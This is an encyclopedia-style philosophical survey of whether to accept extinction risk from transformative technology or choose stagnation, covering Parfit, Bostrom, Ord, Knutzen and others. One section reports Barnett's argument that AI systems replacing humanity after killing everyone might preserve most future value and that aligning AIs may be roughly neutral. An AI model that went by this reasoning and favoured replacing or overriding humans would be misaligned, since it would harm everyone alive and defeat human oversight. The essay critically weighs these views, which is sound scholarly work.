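# Risky technological progress or safe stagnation: whether progress or survival should decide

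## The choice between risky progress and safe stagnation, and three ways to value it

Some technologies could greatly improve human life and could also end it. Synthetic biology and advanced artificial intelligence are standard examples, and Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists both among the technologies that arguably pose very significant risks to humanity. Philosophers and economists have asked how much danger a society should accept for the benefits such a technology might bring, and whether it would be wiser to give the technology up. The answer depends partly on the empirical questions of how likely disaster is and how large the benefits are, and partly on what makes the human future worth having. People who agree on every probability can therefore still disagree about what to do, because they value the future differently.

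In its simplest form, the choice is between risky progress and safe stagnation. Under risky progress, humanity develops a transformative technology that will kill everyone with probability p and will otherwise lead to a much better future. Under safe stagnation, humanity permanently gives up further technological advance and lives on at about its present level. This simplifies real decisions by ruling out waiting, spending a decade making the technology safer, or building a little of it to see what happens. It also assumes that stopping carries no danger of its own, which Aschenbrenner rejects in *The Risks of Stagnation*.

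### The break-even risk

The usual way to compare a gamble with a sure thing is by expected value: list the possible outcomes, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add up the results. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, gives the general formula, a sum over all the ways the world might go. "Value" here means moral value, how good a world is from an impartial standpoint, whatever the person choosing happens to want. With only two ways for the gamble to turn out, the sum is short:

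> Value of developing = (1 − p) × V(success) + p × V(extinction)
>
> Value of stopping = V(stagnation)

Now set V(extinction) at zero. This is mostly a matter of where to start counting. The three futures share one past, so only what follows the decision can separate them, and zero is a natural mark for a future with no people in it. (It does ignore the animals that would outlive us.) The term with extinction drops out, and the two options are equally good when (1 − p) × V(success) = V(stagnation). Solving for p gives the break-even risk, the highest probability of extinction at which developing is still as good in expectation as stopping:

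> p* = 1 − V(stagnation) / V(success)

The break-even risk depends only on the ratio between the value of stagnation and the value of success. If stagnation is worth half as much as success, the break-even risk is 50 per cent, whether the future holds a million lives or a trillion. A vast future does not by itself justify a large gamble, since a stagnant humanity might have a vast future too. The formula does not define what makes one future better than another, and the disagreement starts with that question.

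### What extinction would destroy

The best-known discussion of why extinction matters is at the end of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Everyone agrees that each is worse than the one before. Parfit thinks most people would see a greater difference between peace and the war with survivors, but he believes the difference between that war and extinction is very much greater. He reasons that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so nearly all of the history that could still happen depends on the surviving one per cent.

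Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, roughly quantifies this. If the population holds steady at 10 billion for a billion years after peace, there will be 10 billion billion years of human life. If the survivors of the lesser war need a thousand years to rebuild the population, Pettigrew calculates a loss of a little under 8,000 billion life-years. That is an appalling loss, but less than a millionth of what extinction would take away.

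Parfit adds that two very different groups would share his view. Classical utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total happiness, so for them the crime of destroying mankind would lie in enormously reducing the possible sum. The other group sees little value in the mere sum of happiness and cares instead about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the "ideal goods", which Parfit lists as the sciences, the arts, and moral progress towards a wholly just world-wide community. For them, extinction would be terrible because it would prevent the highest achievements of these kinds, which would come in future centuries.

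Parfit's two groups agree because he asks them only about survival and extinction. They disagree once stagnation is a third option. A humanity that stops advancing but lasts a billion years could still live all of Pettigrew's 10 billion billion life-years, and most of those lives might be happy, so a utilitarian would still find a great deal of value in that future. Someone who cares most about the highest achievements may find none, if those achievements now never come. Mogensen reads Parfit's sentence about highest achievements as a rule that ranks whole worlds by the greatest excellence anyone in them attains. Under that rule, a world that stagnates tomorrow would tie with a world that ends tomorrow, because both have already reached their peak.

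Parfit's discussion leaves out a third position. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. Mogensen discusses applying this idea to humanity itself, an application he credits to Johann Frick. On the simplest version of such a view, what matters is that humanity continues to exist, so a stagnant humanity is as good as an advancing one if it lasts as long.

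### Valuing something for its own sake

A utilitarian who counts only summed welfare, the total of how well all present and future lives go, will want both progress and survival as means to it. Progress such as vaccines makes lives longer and better, and the dead have no welfare. To compete with summed welfare, progress or survival must have final value, which means being valuable for its own sake and not for the sake of something else (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999, *A Distinction in Value*).

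We can test whether someone values knowledge or survival apart from welfare by holding welfare fixed. Consider two histories in which the same people live equally good lives, but only in one do physicists work out what dark matter is. Anyone who thinks that history is better gives knowledge some value beyond the welfare it brings. A similar test for survival is harder to build, because a longer human history nearly always contains more people and so a different total of welfare. We would have to compare, say, a short history with a large population and a long history with a small one, both with the same total welfare, and ask whether the extra centuries are worth something in themselves.

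Many philosophers once treated final value as the same thing as intrinsic value, which depends only on a thing's internal properties. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that the opposite of final value is value as a means, while the opposite of intrinsic value is value that comes from something outside the thing. The difference matters for progress. Mogensen reports the philosopher Thomas Hurka's view that the first proof of a theorem is the most valuable and that repetitions are worth less and less, down to nothing. But a later copy can match the first proof line by line. If the first is worth more, it is because nobody had proved the theorem before, which is a fact outside the proof, though a mathematician can still prize the proof for its own sake.

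### One example, three answers

The following numbers for the formula are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities. The units differ from row to row, so figures in different rows are not comparable.

| What counts | V(success) | V(stagnation) | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed welfare | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
| Further progress only | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Survival only | 1 | 1 | 0% |

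If a technology has an even chance of killing everyone, a utilitarian, who counts total welfare, develops it because its expected welfare is 500, against 10 for stopping. Someone who values only further progress also develops it, because a one-half chance of progress is better than none. Someone who values only survival stops, because stopping makes survival certain. If the risk rises to 99.5 per cent, the utilitarian stops too, because the expected welfare of developing falls to 5. The person who values only progress still develops it, since a 1 in 200 chance of progress, or even one in a billion, is better than none, and becomes indifferent only when extinction is certain. The person who values only survival refuses any risk above zero, because a better future adds no value on this view.

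The 99 per cent break-even risk depends entirely on the assumption that success is worth a hundred times as much as stagnation. That might be so if the technology let humanity spread beyond the Earth and support far more people, or last far longer. If it merely doubled the quality of the same number of lives, success would be worth 20 and stagnation 10, and the break-even risk would be 50 per cent. If success were worth only 11, the break-even risk would fall to about 9 per cent. So whether a utilitarian should accept a given risk depends on a forecast of how much better success would be than stagnation.

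The two lower rows also depend on questionable assumptions. Stagnation scores zero for progress only if all progress stops when technological progress does. But two of Parfit's three ideal goods are the arts and moral progress, and neither obviously needs new technology. If half of the remaining progress could happen without it, stagnation would be worth one half and the break-even risk would fall from 100 to 50 per cent. The survival row holds only if the successful future and the stagnant one last equally long. If success would make humanity last twice as long, and each further century counted the same, the break-even risk in this row would also be 50 per cent.

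The use of expected value is also open to question. At the break-even point in the first row, the utilitarian is indifferent between a sure 10 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of 1,000, with extinction otherwise. Decision theorists call this attitude risk neutral, and many people would find it reckless. Mogensen argues that standard decision theory supports it less than one might expect. Natural extensions of the standard axioms to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes require an upper limit on utility, the quantity whose expected value a rational person maximises. Total welfare seems to have no upper limit, so utility cannot keep rising in proportion to it. A success worth 1,000 might then have much less than a hundred times the utility of a stagnation worth 10.

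The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes a different departure, in which a chooser starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible gain, multiplied by a function of the probability of getting it. A cautious person's function reduces that probability, for example by squaring it, as Mogensen does in an example of his own. With squaring, the break-even point in the stylised choice comes where (1 − p)² × 1,000 = 10, so p is 90 per cent instead of 99. Buchak suggests that treating an even chance as if it were one in six is close to the limit of reasonable caution. A power function that does this lowers the break-even point to about 83 per cent. The results in the two lower rows stay the same, because any positive chance still beats zero and any chance short of certainty still loses to one.

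Risk aversion matters more when some outcomes are worse than extinction. Pettigrew's model includes a long miserable future in which most people suffer for a billion years, perhaps as slaves of a small oligarchy. A risk-averse chooser gives that future extra weight, and Pettigrew argues that such a chooser does better to hasten humanity's end than to secure its survival. The stylised choice leaves such futures out, so extinction is its worst outcome.

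### Stagnation as a catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or could drastically and permanently reduce its potential to develop in desirable ways. It sorts the possible catastrophes into four classes. These include extinction and permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. A halt that people choose would fit this description as well as one forced on them. The stylised choice would then be between a chance of existential catastrophe and the certainty of one, which seems to settle the matter against stopping.

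But two outcomes that share a label are not necessarily equally bad. Greaves explains that the concept covers more than extinction because people who study these risks also worry about outcomes that might be similarly bad, such as a nuclear war from which advanced civilisation never recovers or a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. One definition she considers covers any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value as whatever would be lost if humanity went painlessly extinct immediately, which sets the value of extinction at zero.

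The break-even risk equals this fraction, measured against the successful future. In the example, stopping gives up 990 of a possible 1,000 units of welfare, or 99 per cent. If only further progress counts, stopping gives up everything, and if only survival counts, it gives up nothing and is not a catastrophe. On this definition, then, whether permanent stagnation belongs in the class depends on which valuation one uses. Bostrom defines the class in terms of potential instead of value, but Greaves suggests, without claiming a conclusive argument, that the two approaches are equivalent on the best understanding of "potential".

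How much humanity loses by stopping also depends on what stopping is compared with. Humanity can choose to gamble on success, but it cannot guarantee success. With a 99 per cent risk of extinction, the gamble in the first row has an expected value of 10, the same as stopping, so a utilitarian who stops gives up nothing in expectation. Someone can therefore accept Bostrom's classification and still prefer stagnation when p is high enough.

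### Pure types and actual views

Few authors hold only one of the three views in the table. The utilitarian account comes closest to having its own following. In the abstract of a *Philosophical Quarterly* paper, which Queen's University reproduces, Owen Clifton calls it the dominant view of why humanity should postpone extinction, then lists objections. One is that we have reason to make people happy but not to create happy people. This is close to the intuition of neutrality, on which adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. Someone who accepts that intuition would not put 1,000 in the first row merely because a successful future has more people.

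Other writers combine reasons. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, develops the idea that extinction would cut off valuable cultural progress, but also thinks that lost welfare is probably part of what would make extinction bad. Hurka, whose theory of excellence is among the most developed, leans towards the claim that excellence is the only good but does not fully accept it. Even Pettigrew uses his simple hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain count, just as a concrete example, and says he does not think it correct. For people with mixed views, V(success) and V(stagnation) each include several kinds of value, and the break-even risk depends on how much weight each kind gets.

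## Delaying or advancing the future by a fixed time: what summed welfare recommends

In theory, a utilitarian has a simpler task than someone with mixed views. They need to estimate how much welfare humanity would lose by reaching a better future late or never. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) is an influential attempt at this estimate.

### What a second of delay costs

Bostrom starts from an estimate that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10^10 people, a little more than the Earth's present population, a civilisation that had settled the whole supercluster could number 10^23. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10^23 fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay means more than 10^13 fewer lives.

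That figure is conservative because it assumes that people will still have biological bodies, while the larger one assumes that computers can run human minds. Bostrom cites an estimate that a star with a planet-sized computer around it could yield 10^42 operations per second, and he puts the processing power of a human brain at 10^17 operations per second or less. That gives 10^25 minds per star, and the loss rises to about 10^29 lives per second. Nobody has built anything like these machines, but even the conservative estimate is large enough for the argument.

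Bostrom argues that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their chief goal, even though by their reckoning bringing settlement forward by a single second would do more good than almost any charity could. His reason is that galaxies last for billions of years, while people can only hope to change the date of settlement by years or decades. Suppose the settled future would last a billion years, with the same welfare in each year. A delay of ten million years would lose 1 per cent of that welfare, about as much as one more percentage point of extinction risk would. Bostrom concludes that cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

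The ten-million-year figure assumes that welfare counts equally in every century. Economists often discount the future, giving welfare less weight the later it comes. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, delaying the whole settled future by one year would reduce its present value by about 1 per cent, so cutting risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only about a year. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, rejects discounting welfare merely because it comes later, and says most moral philosophers do too. He adds that people in experiments are roughly indifferent to when a benefit comes if it goes to someone else.

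### A long pause and a permanent stop

On these figures, a pause of a thousand years would take up a millionth of a billion-year future. It would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by about one in a million, as long as the pause itself added no danger.

If humanity stagnated permanently and never left the Earth, it would have about 10^10 people at a time, compared with 10^23 in the settled supercluster. Even if both futures lasted equally long, the stagnant one would contain one ten-trillionth of the welfare. By the break-even formula, a utilitarian choosing between stopping forever and taking the gamble should gamble unless the chance of success was below one in ten trillion. The same person should also be willing to wait a million years to make the gamble slightly safer, because a pause, unlike a permanent stop, keeps nearly all of the settled future.

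*Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this reasoning to artificial intelligence. (Longtermists give the very distant future great weight in present decisions.) In the essay's scenario, humanity judges advanced AI too dangerous and never builds it. People live on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as they do now, until a supervolcano or an asteroid kills them. The essay values this future at a billionth of what was possible and extinction at zero. That difference is tiny compared with the value of a future that realises half of humanity's potential, so the essay concludes that stagnation would be a loss on a scale comparable to extinction.

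The conclusion requires that humanity could not reach the better future without advanced AI. The author argues that AI could speed up research that might otherwise take millennia, and that settlements spread between the stars would almost certainly need autonomous machines to run them. But the first reason shows only that progress without AI would be slow. A delay of 10,000 years would lose one part in 100,000 of a billion-year future, and a small reduction in risk would make up for that. The author thinks reaching that future without AI is practically impossible, a much stronger claim that the essay does little to establish.

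The essay's warning that a pause might become permanent is more persuasive. The institutions that enforce the pause could outlast the reasons for it, or people could lose interest. If a pause lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point but raises the chance of permanent stagnation by one point, it achieves almost nothing by utilitarian standards.

Non-utilitarians have less reason to treat extinction and stagnation as equally bad. Another forum post, *Existential risk is badly named*, recommends discussing them separately, because extinction is bad according to many more moral theories. One reason is that extinction kills everyone alive, while stagnation need not kill anyone.

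### Moving all progress forward by a year

Bostrom estimates the loss from delay on the assumption that the stars will burn out at a fixed time, however late people reach them. A civilisation that starts a year late therefore has one year less. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Ord asks what happens if the date of humanity's end is not fixed.

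He draws a curve of quality of life over time. In his more technical work, the height of the curve represents any kind of value that adds up from year to year, and the area under it is the value of the whole future. If science, institutions, moral norms and everything else move ahead by one year, the curve slides a year to the left. Whether the area grows or shrinks depends on what happens at the right-hand end.

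A simple curve shows the difference:

> v(t) = 1 + t/100, from t = 0 to t = 900

Life is at level 1 today and rises by a hundredth of a level each year, reaching level 10 in year 900, when humanity ends. Total welfare, the area under this curve, is 4,950. If the end date is fixed, advancing progress by a year removes the first year, worth about 1, and adds another year at the end, worth about 10. The total rises by 9, to 4,959. Equivalently, each of the 900 years is a hundredth of a level better than it would have been.

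But suppose humanity ends because of something it invents in year 900. If all progress comes a year earlier, so does that invention. Humanity still skips the first year and gets no extra year in return, so the total falls by about 1, to 4,949. Ord's essay for Forethought compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

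Ord shows that the result hardly depends on the shape of the curve. For a small advance:

> Fixed end: change in value ≈ (final level − present level) × time advanced
>
> Moving end: change in value ≈ −(present level) × time advanced

Neither line includes the length of the future. A one-year advance is worth no more to a humanity that lasts a billion years than to one that lasts a million, unless the longer future also reaches a higher final level. Reducing extinction risk, however, becomes more valuable as the future gets longer, which is why advancing progress compares so poorly with it. In the example, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth about 50, while a one-year advance is worth at most 9. For a future of a million years, Ord estimates that a one-year advance would be roughly as valuable as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving near-term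 dangers, and he thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier to achieve.

The sun burning out or an asteroid strike would end humanity's future at a fixed date, but faster progress could bring forward an end caused by nuclear war or the exhaustion of resources. Ord does not say which kind of end is more likely. He complains that people who argue for faster progress rarely ask this question, although the answer could reverse their conclusion.

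He also limits the argument to making progress happen sooner, and leaves open whether progress is better than none. That is a separate question because, in the example, progress yields 4,950 units of value even if it leads to extinction in year 900. A humanity that stopped today and stayed at level 1 would have to survive for 4,950 years to match it. A utilitarian should therefore favor stopping if people would then survive for a million years, but favor continuing to the fatal invention if a natural disaster would kill them after a thousand years.

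If people can choose when to pause, a later pause is better, because a pause today adds years at level 1, while a pause in year 899 adds years at almost level 10. So if the danger lies in a single late invention, and people can recognise it in time, they should advance until just before it and stay there, though both conditions are hard to meet.

### Replies to Ord

Advancing progress can raise expected welfare even if the date of humanity's end probably isn't fixed. In the example, advancing progress gains 9 if the end is fixed and loses 1 if it moves, so the expected gain is positive whenever the chance of a fixed end is above 10 per cent. With a higher final level, a smaller chance would be enough.

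*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a Substack reply to Ord, builds on this imbalance. It argues that a civilisation that destroys itself was probably fragile, because it had governed itself badly and perhaps not spread far beyond the Earth. A civilisation that lasts until some outside event ends it has probably done better on both counts, so most of the value at stake lies in futures with a fixed end, where faster progress helps. The reply admits that self-destruction might be likely enough to outweigh this. If it is 15 times as likely as a fixed end, and futures with a fixed end are only 10 times as valuable, the argument favours slowing down.

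By Ord's formula, however, the gain from advancing a future with a fixed end depends not on its total value but on how much better life is at the end than it is now. A long, safe future in which life stayed at today's level would have enormous total value, but advancing it by a year would gain nothing. The reply therefore works only if the robust civilisations become much better than today's as well as last. For a utilitarian, settling the stars would meet that condition, but the argument would then rest on a forecast much like Bostrom's.

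Another reply is that faster progress might lower the risk. The Substack author gives two ways this could happen, both from the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner. People would spend less time at each dangerous level of technology, and richer societies would be willing to pay more for safety. Ord allows for the first. If advancing by a year skips the danger that year would have brought, the advance can be good even when it also brings humanity's end closer.

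In the example, suppose the coming year carries a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction. Skipping the year avoids that risk to a future worth about 4,950, which is a gain of about 5, but loses the year itself, which is worth 1. The advance is therefore worth about 4 overall. It would break even if the chance of extinction in the skipped year were about 1 in 5,000, and for a much longer future a far smaller chance would be enough.

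Whether an advance skips any danger depends on where the danger comes from. State risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. For example, asteroids threaten people until they can deflect them, so getting the technology sooner avoids some risk. People run a transition risk once, when they move to a new condition, such as by inventing a dangerous machine, and hurrying only makes them run it sooner. In his Forethought essay, Ord says that there is little natural extinction risk for progress to remove, and that progress seems to have introduced larger risks. But state risk can also be human-made, as with nuclear arsenals that stand ready for decades, so his point only weakens the reply.

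Ord is more hopeful about advancing some kinds of progress ahead of others. Improving institutions or moral understanding sooner, without speeding up dangerous technologies, might make humanity safer. But if advancing everything would do harm and advancing these parts would do good, then advancing only the remaining parts must do more harm than advancing everything. Ord accepts that this could be a reason to delay technological and economic progress. The Substack author doubts that anyone can tell the safe parts from the dangerous ones in advance. Early nuclear physicists, for example, could not foresee where their research would lead.

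### The people who would never exist

These calculations count it as a loss when a happy person never comes to exist. People who accept the intuition of neutrality disagree, so they don't consider it a loss that ten trillion people fail to exist with each second of delay.

A person-affecting view goes further and counts only effects on particular people, in practice those already alive. Bostrom explains that it does not count future generations because any decision with large effects changes which sperm fertilises which egg, and therefore who is born. People born after a bad decision cannot complain that it made them worse off, because without it they would not have been born.

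On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad because it cuts existing lives short. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that six billion people would lose an average of 40 years each, or 240 billion years of life. He places this in the same range as the toll of poverty, hunger and disease, which makes preventing extinction one very important cause among several. Speed matters more to a person-affecting utilitarian than to a total utilitarian. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to give less than a 1 per cent chance that some people now alive will live to enjoy the settled universe. Those people need medicine to halt ageing before they die, so a long pause would take away their chance. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh the risk of people dying in a catastrophe against the risk of them dying of old age while waiting.

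A strict person-affecting view also gives a different answer in the 900-year example. If progress moves forward by a year, people alive today gain a hundredth of a level in each year they have left. If the end moves forward too, people living nine centuries from now lose a year. The view therefore favours the advance whether or not the end moves.

The best-known objection to neutrality is that it leads to contradictions. Ann might never exist, have a fairly good life, or have an excellent one, with everyone else equally well off in each case. If adding Ann leaves the world exactly as good as before, both worlds with Ann are as good as the world without her, and so as good as each other. But the world where her life is excellent is plainly better. The philosopher John Broome, who named the intuition, discusses the problem in *Weighing Lives* (2004).

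A defender of neutrality can answer that a world with one more happy person may be neither better nor worse without being equally good. Someone may be unable to rank a career in law against one in music, even if the salary in law rises slightly. Worlds with and without Ann may be hard to compare in the same way. Broome replies that neutrality could then offset real harms. Suppose Bob is at level 6 in a first world without Ann. In a second, Bob is at 6 and Ann is at 1, and in a third, both are at 5. The third is better than the second if Ann's gain of 4 outweighs Bob's loss of 1. If the third were also worse than the first, the second would be worse than the first, which neutrality rules out. So the third is not worse than the first, even though Bob is worse off and the only other change is the supposedly neutral addition of Ann. Someone who accepts this could not always object to a technology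 that harms existing people but fills the universe with new ones.

Another difficulty is that most people who are neutral about creating happy lives still think it bad to create miserable ones. If the happy lives in a long future count for nothing and the miserable ones count against it, even a future of mostly happy lives is a net loss. Extinction would then prevent that loss, though it would still harm the people it killed.

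These objections do not show that every extra life counts in full, but Bostrom's argument still holds if extra lives are given a smaller weight. Counting each at a millionth of its welfare would reduce the loss from ten trillion lives a second to the equivalent of ten million. Avoiding the conclusion requires giving extra lives almost no weight or limiting how much they can add in total.

### If artificial minds count

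Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, raises a different objection, which a committed utilitarian might accept. The usual argument for delaying AI gives human extinction a value of zero. That is reasonable if an asteroid kills everyone, because nobody remains to settle the stars. But AI systems able to kill everyone would presumably still be running afterwards, and might build a civilisation and spread through the universe. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but if the machines' welfare counts as much as ours, most of the welfare that Bostrom wanted to protect might still exist.

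Bostrom's figures make this hard to dismiss. His 10^29 lives per second are minds running on computers, so anyone who uses that number already accepts that such minds can count.

With the distant future set aside, Barnett compares the risk to people now alive with what AI could do for them. He would accept a year's delay to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to cut it by one. One percentage point of risk to eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths. He estimates that nearly a billion people would die during the decade from diseases and ageing that AI might have helped to cure. (That assumes the cures would arrive about as soon as the AI did.)

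A total utilitarian must still count the distant future, however. Let r be the value of the AI civilisation as a fraction of the human one. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point then saves 1 per cent of the future's value multiplied by (1 − r). In a billion-year future, this is worth a delay of five million years if r is 0.5, and 100,000 years if r is 0.99. Barnett's ten-year delay is worthwhile unless r is above 0.999999. The argument for delay therefore holds unless the two civilisations have almost exactly the same expected value, or the AI civilisation would be better.

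Barnett's earlier post on AIs that do not share human preferences, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, gives reasons to take that last possibility seriously. Few humans are utilitarians, and most want comfort for themselves and their families far more than they want to fill the universe with happy beings. Many would also leave wild places untouched where a utilitarian might put computers running happy minds. Barnett sees no strong reason to expect unaligned AIs to do worse than humans by utilitarian standards, and finds it plausible that making AIs share human preferences is roughly neutral for total welfare.

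One reply is that the machines might not be conscious, in which case their civilisation would contain no happiness. Barnett answers that consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a very simple flatworm, and that leading theories explain it by how a mind processes information, which does not require biology. This makes machine consciousness possible, but it does not make r equal to 1. If there is an even chance that the machines feel nothing, they would have to be worth twice as much as humans if conscious for the expected values to match.

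Paul Christiano, whom Barnett quotes, raises another worry by comparing AI to the corporations people create. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of some equivalent of profit. Barnett replies that a being can get real satisfaction from achieving even an odd goal, much as a person can enjoy owning a luxury watch. He also expects AIs trained on human writing to pick up many human ideas about what is worth wanting. But a civilisation that produces satisfaction only as a by-product may create far less of it than one that aims for it. Even a few people who wanted to use distant resources to create happy lives could produce much of the future's welfare, so the comparison may depend on whether humans or AIs are more likely to include such a minority.

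Barnett also doubts that anyone can foresee effects over billions of years. He says a delay would have to change the distant future permanently, and it might only postpone a world that AIs will control anyway. That is a fair demand, but a delay could meet it by letting people decide what kind of AIs take over, if that choice is hard to reverse. Whether extra time would help them choose well is an empirical question, and Barnett thinks it would not help much. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. However, people can learn from accidents this way only if someone survives the first one. Titotal, a commenter on Barnett's post, agrees that people adapt to technology as it spreads, but points out that adapting is harder when change comes very fast.

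In the earlier post, Barnett considers three moral views: total utilitarianism, concern for people now alive, and concern for the survival of the human species. He thinks only the third clearly supports a long delay. Someone who held it might put off a cure for ageing by a century to lower the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, although billions would die in the meantime. Barnett rejects this view because it favours humans merely for belonging to their species.

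## Stopping with science unfinished: the value of progress

On all three views that Barnett considers, a discovery or a work of art has value only for what it does for people's welfare or the survival of the species. If physicists stopped work forever tomorrow, someone who held one of those views would regret the lost cures and machines but not the unanswered questions. Many people would regret the unanswered questions too, and would feel that humanity had stopped in the middle of something.

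The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1978) expresses a similar feeling about extinction in *On maximizing happiness*. He wants humanity to continue, but not for the sake of future people's welfare, since he sees no reason to create people merely because they would be happy. In a passage that Knutzen quotes, he writes that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because it has been exciting so far and some of its long-term endeavours are incomplete. He also hints at a duty to finish important business, which other duties could outweigh. But he treats his wish as a personal preference and does not claim that others ought to share it.

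### Which unfinished projects matter

Knutzen looks for a reason why other people should share Bennett's preference. He proposes that some further developments in culture, including science, would be good, and that extinction would be bad partly because it would rule them out. He calls the paper exploratory and tries to work out what the view could be, without defending it against every objection. He does not offer it as the whole explanation, because he also thinks that bringing a happy person into the world benefits that person, which may give others a weak reason to do it. The proposal matters more to people who accept the intuition of neutrality, because they cannot appeal to the happy lives that extinction would prevent.

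He argues from history that humanity has barely started. People took about a million years to get from one style of stone tool to the next, while relativity and quantum mechanics are only about a century old. But rapid recent progress is weak evidence of how much is left, since people often fill in a crossword fastest near the end.

Knutzen values development rather than preservation. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler also thinks extinction would be bad because of what it would do to human culture, but he starts from people's attachment to things they already value, and they could keep those things forever without adding to them. Knutzen wants each generation to build on what it inherits. He finds this idea in Adam Ferguson, who wrote in 1767 that other animals develop fully within a single life, while humans add to what earlier ages began. Knutzen drops much of what older writers attached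 to the idea, such as the belief that providence guarantees progress or that Europe leads it.

Only some worthwhile goals are reasons to keep humanity going. Knutzen separates moral goals, such as fairness and the end of exploitation, from nonmoral ones, such as knowledge, friendship and beauty. He accepts that feeding everyone may be more important than sending another probe into space. But nobody goes hungry in a world without people, so the duty to feed people applies only if they exist and gives no reason for them to exist. Learning whether intelligent beings live elsewhere might be a reason to keep humanity going, because somebody has to exist to learn it.

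The goal must also be one that people can reach or at least approach. Philosophers call projects with such a goal telic, from the Greek word for an end. Knutzen's main example is science, which he takes to aim at a systematic understanding of nature. Limits in nature or the human mind may keep scientists from reaching that goal, but they can get closer. Art seems different, because people can want it to continue but it makes little sense to hope that they will complete it. After visiting the cave paintings at Lascaux, Picasso reportedly said that artists had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. Knutzen calls the value of continuing a project "perpetuation-value" and the value of approaching or reaching its goal "progress-value", and he builds his account on progress-value. Of Parfit's three ideal goods, only the sciences clearly qualify.

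Starting something does not by itself make it worth finishing. A climber halfway up a mountain has a reason to go on only if reaching the top is worth something, perhaps as an achievement or an experience. Likewise, people should carry on with science because understanding nature is valuable.

Nobody alive today is likely to see science completed, and most people take no part in it. Knutzen compares it to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes, in which every runner shares the win, including those who died long before the finish. He doesn't want to rely too heavily on this shared credit, because it would be narcissistic to care about humanity's discoveries mainly for our own small share in them, and people can want the discoveries to be made by someone else.

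He also sets aside any debt to the dead. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, defend the similarly named Unfinished Business Account, which relies on such a debt. On their account, if someone makes a great sacrifice, reasonably believing it will let others achieve a greater good, those who then fail to promote that good wrong that person. Knutzen is sceptical that such debts explain why extinction would be bad.

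### Meaning without extra welfare

Progress in science usually makes people better off, so it might be valuable only because it increases welfare. Knutzen finds this view attractive but argues for an alternative, that progress makes human history more meaningful. He draws on the philosopher Susan Wolf, who distinguishes a meaningful life from a happy one and from a moral one. Parents want their child's life to have enough meaning, but they would not want the child to sacrifice everything else for more of it. Meaning can therefore compete with the other things that are good for a person. Knutzen extends the concept from single lives to human history as a whole, which has collective meaningfulness when people make progress on worthwhile projects shared across generations.

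A collectively meaningful history is more than a collection of meaningful lives. If physical limits ended all significant cultural development a million years from now, people would still have friends, make art and enjoy thinking about quantum physics, so their own lives might be rich in meaning. But nothing that happened from then on would take humanity any further, and in that respect Knutzen thinks their future would not be very meaningful.

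He then asks whether it is better for humanity to last longer with a culture that barely develops, or to end sooner after reaching its full cultural potential. The average person is equally well off in both futures, so the longer one has more total welfare. Knutzen describes this as a choice between more welfare and more meaning, and suggests that if people can rationally trade one for the other, meaning must have value of its own. He does not say how much, but points out that meaning could have some weight even if welfare almost always outweighed it.

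A sceptic may wonder what the point of progress is if it leaves nobody better off. Knutzen compares such progress to a human chain of lights that would look beautiful from space, though no one will ever see it from there and the people holding the lights gain nothing. Making the chain would be pointless, and progress without welfare might be too. He has some sympathy with this objection, but replies that science aims at something of real worth, and that demanding a welfare benefit simply assumes that nothing else matters. This is a fair defence, but it gives people who think only welfare matters no reason to change their minds. His main positive evidence is his judgement about an imagined case in which scientists discover a unified theory of all physical forces and future people are no better off for it. He finds it obvious that the discovery would still be meaningful, and the paper offers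 little other evidence for readers who don't.

Another objection applies to any view that adds a further value to welfare. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) starts with a future in which everyone's life is slightly worse than no life at all. This future seems worse than extinction. He then improves the lives one at a time until all of them are barely worth living, at which point survival seems better. If only welfare counts, survival becomes better once the total good in these lives outweighs the bad, but if something else counts too, survival can become better while the bad still outweighs the good. Fanciullo finds this hard to accept, and thinks that any rule designed to prevent it would be arbitrary.

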